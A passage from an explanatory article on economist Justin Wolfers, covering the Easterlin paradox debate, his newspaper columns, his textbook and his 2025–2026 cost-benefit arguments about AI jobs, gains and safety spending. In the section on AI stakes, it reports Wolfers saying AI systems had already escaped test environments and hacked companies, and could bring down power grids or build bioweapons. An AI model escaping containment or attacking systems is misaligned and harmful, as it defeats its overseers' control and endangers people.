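The answer also depends on which survey question researchers use. In Brookings' *More on the Easterlin Paradox*, Carol Graham, who studies happiness there, objected that Wolfers and Stevenson relied mainly on the ladder question. In answering it, people compare their lives with the best life they can imagine, which may lead them to think about money and status. Answers to other well-being questions relate differently to income.

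### Satiation

Some researchers accepted that money helps poor people and poor countries but argued for satiation, the idea that beyond some income, more money no longer raises well-being. Stevenson and Wolfers tested this in a short paper in 2013. They chose an income $k$ at which basic needs might be met and let the slope differ on either side of it:

$$W = \alpha + \beta_{\text{poor}}\,\mathbf{1}(Y<k)\,\log\frac{Y}{k} + \beta_{\text{rich}}\,\mathbf{1}(Y\ge k)\,\log\frac{Y}{k} + \varepsilon$$

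The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each person or country counts towards only one of the slopes. The slope $\beta_{\text{rich}}$ would be zero under complete satiation, and positive but smaller than $\beta_{\text{poor}}$ under a weaker version of the idea.

They found no support for either version. The result held for several cutoffs, datasets and questions about well-being, and for comparisons between and within countries. Another $1,000 may still make little difference to a rich person, since it is a small percentage of a high income. Surveys reach very few people with extremely high incomes, so the test can't rule out satiation among them.

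### Easterlin's reply

In *Paradox Lost?* (2016), Easterlin argued that most of this evidence did not address the paradox. The paradox says that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but that this relationship disappears in long-term trends. Comparing rich countries with poor ones therefore can't refute it. Easterlin accepts that happiness rises and falls with the economy in the short run, and cites a 2003 paper by Wolfers among the early evidence for this.

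Easterlin's test used 43 countries, each with at least three surveys of life satisfaction spanning ten years or more and at least one full cycle of boom and slump. For each country, he estimated the annual change in satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 10, and compared it with the rate of economic growth. An extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with an extra 0.001 points of satisfaction a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that rate, a century of the extra growth would raise satisfaction by 0.1 points, compared with a gap of about five points between the most and least satisfied countries.

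Easterlin criticized the methods of a 2012 paper that Stevenson and Wolfers wrote with Daniel Sacks. For one of their two datasets, they used only each country's first and last surveys, which were 11 years apart on average and sometimes as little as three. They left out a more recent round of that survey. They divided the other dataset into ten-year segments, even though some countries had 30 years of data. Easterlin thought these choices made them likely to pick up the short-run relationship.

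The former communist countries show how this could happen. Slovenia's economy shrank sharply from 1986 to 1992 and then recovered, but its satisfaction surveys began only in 1992, so they missed the collapse and recorded only the rise in satisfaction during the recovery. When Easterlin added 15 such countries to the original 43, the relationship between growth and satisfaction became positive and statistically significant.

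Wolfers had answered an earlier version of this argument in Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*. He denied that the result depended on the former communist countries, and said that growth and satisfaction were positively related in each comparison he made, though not always significantly. He wrote that one could reasonably call the data too noisy to be convincing, but that they were not proof that growth fails to raise satisfaction.

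Easterlin's own estimate illustrates the problem. His reported p-value of 0.761 implies a standard error of about 0.003, so the data are compatible with a slope from about −0.005 to 0.007. If growth over time had the same effect as income differences between countries, the slope would be roughly 0.009, assuming that individual answers have a standard deviation of a little over two points. The data therefore count against an effect that large, but they can't rule out one half the size, which would still add almost half a point over a century.

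The dispute has continued. O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin on these data, argues that the surveys best suited to studying long periods show a smaller relationship with growth, and sometimes a negative one. Stevenson and Wolfers have the stronger case on comparisons between countries and on satiation. Neither side has enough data to settle the question of long-run growth.

Richer people may be more satisfied because of their money, but satisfied or healthy people may also earn more. Wolfers discussed this problem in an August 2018 *New York Times* column, "Money Really Does Lead to a More Satisfying Life". The column drew on a study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, who surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Among people with the same chance of winning, luck decides who gets the money, so the winners should otherwise resemble the losers.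 Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect didn't fade over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, which fits Graham's point that the question matters.

The lottery study is better evidence than a survey would be that money itself makes people more satisfied, but it can't settle the argument with Easterlin. A lottery winner gets richer while the neighbours don't, so the gain in satisfaction could come from relative income.

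### Newspaper columns

Wolfers had written for newspapers since his student days and covered prediction markets for the *Wall Street Journal*'s website during the 2008 election. From 2011 to 2013 he was a columnist for Bloomberg View, the opinion section of Bloomberg News, usually writing with Stevenson.

In a July 2012 column, Stevenson and Wolfers called Washington's argument over economic policy "phony". They cited a University of Chicago survey of leading economists from the left and right. Most agreed that Obama's stimulus and the bank bailouts had kept unemployment down, and few thought his energy policy had raised petrol prices. Stevenson and Wolfers mainly blamed Republicans for ignoring this consensus. They had a fair point about the facts, but the same economists were much less united on whether the stimulus would prove worth its cost, which is closer to what politicians were arguing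 about.

Wolfers became a contributing columnist for *The New York Times* in January 2014. At first he wrote mostly for The Upshot, which the paper launched that April to explain politics and economics through data. His CV lists well over a hundred *Times* columns by the end of 2021. Many were quick analyses of the monthly jobs report or of betting odds on an election. Others used a simple count to illustrate a social problem.

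One of his newspaper columns, "Fewer Women Run Big Companies Than Men Named John", came out in March 2015. Among the chief executives of 1,500 large American companies, 5.3 per cent were called John and 4.1 per cent were women. These figures show how few women become chief executives, but not whether the cause is discrimination by boards, a shortage of women in the jobs below, or something else.

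The following month, Wolfers, David Leonhardt and Kevin Quealy published "1.5 Million Missing Black Men". Among people aged 25 to 54 who were not in jail, they found 83 black men for every 100 black women, compared with 99 white men for every 100 white women. They attributed nearly 600,000 of the missing men to higher imprisonment rates and most of the rest to early death. The census misses black men more often than black women, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it would still be large because of prison and early death.

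Wolfers also wrote often about how economists treat women, and he served on the American Economic Association's committee on the status of women in the profession from 2016 to 2018. For a 2021 working paper, he, Pascaline Dupas and other economists had observers record what happened in hundreds of research seminars. Female presenters got more questions than male presenters, and the questions were more likely to be patronising or hostile. The difference remained when they compared talks in similar fields and seminar series.

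Wolfers made his best-known forecast as a columnist early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 April 2020 the government reported an unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent for March. That figure came from a survey taken in the middle of the month, before most of the closures, and nearly 10 million people had since applied for unemployment benefits. In a column that his CV dates to 4 April, Wolfers estimated that the true rate was already about 13 per cent.

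Ten million people were about 6 per cent of the labour force, and adding them to the March figure gives an unemployment rate of about 10.5 per cent. An estimate of 13 per cent therefore also has to allow for people who had lost their jobs but had not yet managed to claim benefits, or could not claim them.

The official rate for April, published on 8 May, was 14.7 per cent. It describes the middle of the month, after roughly 12 million more claims, so if it was right, his estimate of 13 per cent was probably too high for the start of April. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that interviewers had recorded many laid-off workers as employed but absent, and that the rate would otherwise have been almost 5 points higher. Against a corrected rate of nearly 20 per cent, his estimate looks reasonable. It was certainly a better guide to early April than the 4.4 per cent then in the news.

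By May 2026 Wolfers was a former columnist and contributor at the *Times*, according to the paper's profile of him, *Justin Wolfers, Cable's Favorite Economist, Joins the Creator Economy* (O'Keefe, 2026).

### The textbook

Stevenson and Wolfers's *Principles of Economics* has a first edition dated 2020 and a second dated 2023. Macmillan Learning also publishes it as separate volumes on microeconomics and macroeconomics. The book is built around four principles:

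- **Cost-benefit:** do something if its benefits are at least as large as its costs.
- **Opportunity cost:** the true cost of a choice is the best alternative you give up.
- **Marginal:** when deciding how much of something to do, ask whether to do one more.
- **Interdependence:** your best choice depends on your other choices, on what other people do, on other markets and on what you expect to happen.

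The first three combine into a rule that students use throughout the book: keep going until the benefit of one more unit no longer exceeds its cost. Take a bakery that can sell any number of loaves at $5 each. Its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more loaf, is $3 for the first loaf, $4 for the second and $6 for the third. It should bake two. If the price rises to $6, the third loaf is also worth baking. Repeating this for every price gives the bakery's supply curve, which is therefore also its marginal cost curve. The same reasoning gives a shopper's demand curve and the number of workers an employer should hire.

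Earlier textbooks cover these ideas too. The leading one, by Greg Mankiw, for whom Wolfers once worked as a research assistant, opens with ten principles, some of which overlap with these four. Mankiw's ten include statements about how the whole economy behaves, such as the effect of printing too much money. Stevenson and Wolfers's four are all about making decisions, and their book puts the student in the position of a shopper, a manager or someone choosing a career. It also has whole chapters on strategy, uncertainty and situations in which one side knows more than the other.

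Stevenson and Wolfers begin the macroeconomics chapters with a central bank that sets interest rates, whereas many introductory courses explain recessions and inflation mainly with aggregate demand and aggregate supply curves. Interest rates affect how much people and businesses spend, and spending affects inflation. This approach is closer to how the Federal Reserve describes its decisions, so students can use it to follow the news. The book also covers the older model, so lecturers can keep teaching it.

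In 2023 the publisher published an Australian version with Richard Holden and a Canadian one with Kevin Milligan and Philip Oreopoulos. There are also Korean and Italian translations. O'Keefe calls the textbook "highly successful", and by 2026 Wolfers was using his income from it to fund a new media company.

Stevenson and Wolfers covered similar material in *Think Like an Economist*, a podcast they designed as a 40-episode short course. The Ford School describes the podcast's purpose as helping people make better decisions at work, at home and in their communities.

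## Public teaching and views on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Wolfers was discussing AI in public by 2023, when the consulting firm McKinsey interviewed him. In October 2024, he gave a talk at Princeton on teaching economics with AI. He made a fuller argument about who would profit from AI in September 2025, in *Why the AI Revolution Could Make or Break the Economy*, an episode of Prof G Markets, a business podcast hosted by Scott Galloway and Ed Elson.

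### Who gains from cheap AI?

Wolfers called this "the most important conversation in economics that we're not having", according to *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*, a critical Aussienomics blog post that quotes him at length. If an AI system can do the job of someone who earns $500 a week, who gets the $500 depends on how much competition there is.

If several companies sell equally good AI, each can win customers by undercutting the others, so the price falls to the marginal cost of running a finished model once more. That cost is very low, and Wolfers rounded it down to zero. The work still gets done, but the AI companies earn almost nothing from it. The gain goes to either the worker or the employer, and Wolfers thought policy would strongly influence which.

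If one company's model is so much better that it has no real competitors, the company can charge $499 a week, because the employer still saves a dollar by switching. Neither the worker nor the employer gains much, and the AI company's shareholders get nearly all the gains.

Competition between AI companies might not prevent this, since they all need Nvidia's chips to train their models. If Nvidia had no serious rival, it could raise its prices and collect the profit itself. Wolfers also saw a conflict between keeping prices low and giving companies enough reason to innovate. He admitted to "mildly overstating the case", but his main point was that small details of market structure could decide who benefits.

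Aussienomics first objects that marginal cost isn't zero. That is true, because every answer uses electricity and time on expensive chips, but the argument only requires the cost to be well below the wage. If the AI cost $50 a week to run, there would still be $450 to divide.

The second objection is more serious. Aussienomics argues that AI is turning out to make workers more productive rather than replace them. In that case, employers might want more staff and pay them more. Wolfers's example assumes full replacement, so it can't be used to judge how likely that is.

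Aussienomics also argues that no company could keep such a position. Rivals are already developing chips to compete with Nvidia's, and the bottleneck may move from chips to energy or data centres. This is a good reason to doubt that one firm will end up with most of the national income. It is less reassuring for workers, because profits that move from a chip maker to the owner of a power station still don't reach the person who used to earn $500.

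In the competitive case, Wolfers also left out consumers when he divided the gain from AI between "you or your boss". If employers all replaced $500 workers with nearly free AI, competition would force them to cut their prices, and consumers would receive much of the gain. But someone who has lost their wages can't buy much even at low prices, so the policy question remains.

### Platypus Economics

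Wolfers launched Platypus Economics in May 2026 to publish a newsletter, videos, podcasts and short social media clips. He explained the name in the Ford School's *Justin Wolfers launches Platypus Economics to bring economic thinking to everyday life* (2026). When the British first saw a platypus, one of them was sure that someone had sewn it together from other animals and asked for scissors to cut it up. Wolfers takes this as a warning against trusting a theory over the evidence.

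Wolfers got the idea for the format from his students, who watch far more YouTube than television. At 53, he said he was prepared to learn how TikTok works and fit economics into two minutes. He says in *Platypus Economics* that the newsletter has over 56,000 subscribers. Its articles are free, and paying members get extras such as an audio introduction to economics that he made with Stevenson.

Much of the project is commentary on the news. Wolfers told the Ford School that the Pentagon's figure of $25 billion for the war in Iran left out most of the economic cost, which he put at hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. In October 2026 he argued that distrust of how the government manages the economy explains a 30-point gap in consumer sentiment.

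Wolfers is also chief economist at MeidasTouch, a left-leaning media network that began in 2020 as a campaign against Donald Trump. This role is relevant to his frequent criticism of the Trump administration, but less so to his views on AI, because economists don't divide neatly by party on that subject.

### Layoffs and jobs

In 2026 Wolfers called AI a "convenient excuse" for layoffs. He also said AI was not yet measurably changing the economy, but that it would. The first claim is plausible, since a company cutting staff because of weak sales would probably rather talk about new technology.

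The second claim seems to be about jobs and productivity, meaning that companies were spending heavily on AI before it had much effect on how the rest of the economy worked. It can't be about investment, because in September 2026 Wolfers described spending on AI as one of the driving forces of the American economy.

The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen wrote *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a well-known paper on AI and young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), they found that AI had not displaced workers on a large scale, but that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

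These studies don't directly test the "convenient excuse" claim, because they measure employment and hiring rather than companies' reasons for layoffs. They do suggest that Wolfers's description fits the whole labour market better than it fits young people looking for a first job. A company can also stop recruiting juniors without laying anyone off.

In a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

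By then, economists were having the conversation that Wolfers had found missing. In July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement organised by Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The statement warned of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, with possible large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 had signed two days later. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

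### What is AI safety worth?

Two months later, public attention moved from jobs to human extinction. On 9 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared AI could kill everyone. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown.

Wolfers responded on 23 September with "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?", which he answered with a cost-benefit calculation of the kind he teaches in his textbook. He went over the argument again in November in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (Wolfers, 2026), beginning with airbags.

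Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. To compare money with lives, the government uses the "value of a statistical life", which is based on how much people will pay for a slightly lower chance of dying. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Wolfers uses that $10 million figure, so airbags provide $50 billion of benefits for $6 billion. The benefits would cover the cost even if airbags saved only 600 lives a year.

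Wolfers then applied the same logic to AI, relying on work by his friend Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones starts with a 1 per cent risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

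The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the risk completely, and no one knows how to do that. Jones therefore built a model in which spending removes part of the risk:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money could eliminate, $x$ is spending per person, $N$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ measures how effective the spending is. The first dollars reduce the risk the most, and no amount of money reduces it below $(1-\varphi)\delta_0$. In Jones's central case the risk is 1 per cent and money could eliminate at most half of it.

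In most of the scenarios Jones considered, the best policy was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. The average across his simulations was above 8 per cent. Wolfers took the lower figure as a conservative estimate, or more than $300 billion a year for the United States.

That sounds enormous, but it is about $900 for each American. If $V$ is the value of a life and $\Delta\delta$ is the reduction in risk, spending $c$ per person is worthwhile when

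$$\Delta\delta \times V > c$$

With $V$ at $10 million and $c$ at $900, the risk has to fall by 0.009 percentage points, or about 1 in 11,000. If the risk starts at 1 per cent, a year's spending would have to lower it to 0.991 per cent.

### Objections to the calculation

The weakest part of the comparison is the evidence. Engineers can crash cars with and without airbags and count deaths on the roads, but nobody can measure how much $300 billion would reduce the risk from an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Jones therefore drew his inputs from wide ranges, with the initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent and the spending anywhere from useless to highly effective, and his averages depend on those ranges. When the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend in his model is zero.

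The low break-even point is a partial answer. The $300 billion would need to buy only a 1 in 11,000 reduction, but it still has to go to something that works. Spending that much well in the first year would be hard because the field has a limited number of trained researchers. The calculation makes a better case for expanding safety research quickly, and checking the results, than for immediately fixing a budget of 1 per cent of GDP.

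In a question-and-answer video, Wolfers's producer, Augusta, also asked him whether safety measures could leave AI's performance unharmed, just as airbags don't make a car drive any worse. If the measures make AI less useful or delay it, their cost includes the lost benefits as well as the $300 billion. If a new medicine is delayed, for example, the resulting deaths belong in the same calculation.

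In *The Big Whine* (2026), the economist Dean Baker doubts that AI deserves this much attention. He accepts that it might cause extinction but thinks a nuclear war started by Trump is far more likely. He also asks why AI executives who fear a catastrophe don't close their companies. His suspicion of the executives is reasonable, but it doesn't affect an academic economist's calculation, and a larger risk elsewhere doesn't make this one unimportant. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports doing more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They don't need to assume that today's voters would make extreme sacrifices for distant generations.

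Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, disagrees about what the danger is. In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, and that the right policies depend on which it is. The distinction affects what to spend the money on more than whether to spend it. Work on how training produces bad behaviour would be useful either way, but plans for containing a vastly superior system would matter less if Acemoglu is right.

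In an earlier paper, Jones asked when much higher living standards would be worth the risk of extinction. The answer depended on what he assumed about utility, the measure economists use for how much people value what they consume. With logarithmic utility, large enough gains could justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. When he assumed that extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk was much lower.

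A simplified version shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, extinction has a utility of zero, and AI would multiply consumption by $G$ if all went well. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any extinction risk below

$$\delta^* = \frac{\log G}{5+\log G}$$

The acceptable risk is about 33 per cent if consumption rises twelvefold and 58 per cent if it rises a thousandfold, and it approaches 100 per cent as consumption keeps growing. Replacing $\log G$ with $1 - 1/G$, which corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, limits the acceptable risk to 1 in 6, even if consumption becomes infinite, because extra consumption can then add only so much to a person's life.

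This is slightly awkward for Wolfers, whose research with Stevenson found that well-being keeps rising with the logarithm of income and shows no sign of satiation. Treating those survey answers about life satisfaction as a utility function would favour the first formula. But the surveys don't measure how people would choose between wealth and extinction, and they include nobody a thousand times richer than people are today.

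The choice of formula also matters more for deciding whether to build dangerous AI than for deciding whether to make it safer. Both formulas start from the same value of life, so they give similar answers about paying $900 for a small reduction in risk. Other economists have gone further than Wolfers on whether to build it. *The Economics of p(doom)* models growth and extinction together, and includes cases in which a typical person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

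### Trillions and quintillions

Slowing AI down could also hurt the people who have invested in it. Wolfers (2026) discussed this worry in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* on 28 September. Augusta asked whether adding guardrails meant accepting that America might lose its bet on AI. Wolfers said yes, and that people should get more comfortable with losing that bet.

His reason was the size of the stakes. He reckoned the investment so far amounted to only a year or two of economic growth. Economists generally think new ideas drive growth in the long run, and until now people have had to come up with them. If AI can design better AI, machines could produce the ideas, and growth could become much faster than ever before. Wolfers listed longer lives, more leisure and less drudgery among the possible gains.

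He put human existence on the other side. AI systems had already escaped from test environments and hacked companies, but he was more worried that systems ten, a hundred or a thousand times more powerful might bring down a power grid or develop a biological weapon. He gave no probability, writing, "Not saying it will happen, but I'm definitely not saying it won't." He added that he is usually the one telling people to calm down.

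Wolfers guessed that these stakes run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so a loss of trillions has "too few zeros" to matter. Valuing each life at $10 million is enough to reach quadrillions, since 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 quadrillion and everyone on Earth about $80 quadrillion. Reaching a quintillion dollars would take 100 billion lives, so he would have to count future generations or put a very high value on the benefits of AI.

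Counting zeros is a good answer to someone who wants to protect AI shares no matter what, but it doesn't show that a particular guardrail is worth having, because the possible benefits of AI are huge too. A rule that delayed those benefits by several years and barely reduced the danger could do more harm than good, however little one cares about investors. A collapse in one of the economy's main sources of growth could also put many other people out of work. The first post is stronger because it compares the cost of safety with the reduction in risk it might bring.

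Augusta also asked how people should share any gains from AI. Wolfers predicted that in an unregulated market, most of the money would go to whoever owns the scarce inputs, possibly a few people or a single monopolist. He had said something similar about Nvidia a year earlier, but this time he didn't name a company. He and Augusta thought it would be wrong for a few Americans to become very rich while most barely got by.

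He said this was his opinion as a citizen. He wrote that a PhD in economics gave him no extra authority on what is fair, and that "a market creates an equilibrium, not a moral judgement". That is a sensible limit on an economist's expertise, but his safety calculation also involves ethics. Using $10 million for every American life, rich or poor, is partly a moral choice, and so is leaving out people in other countries and people not yet born. Including either group would raise the amount worth spending.
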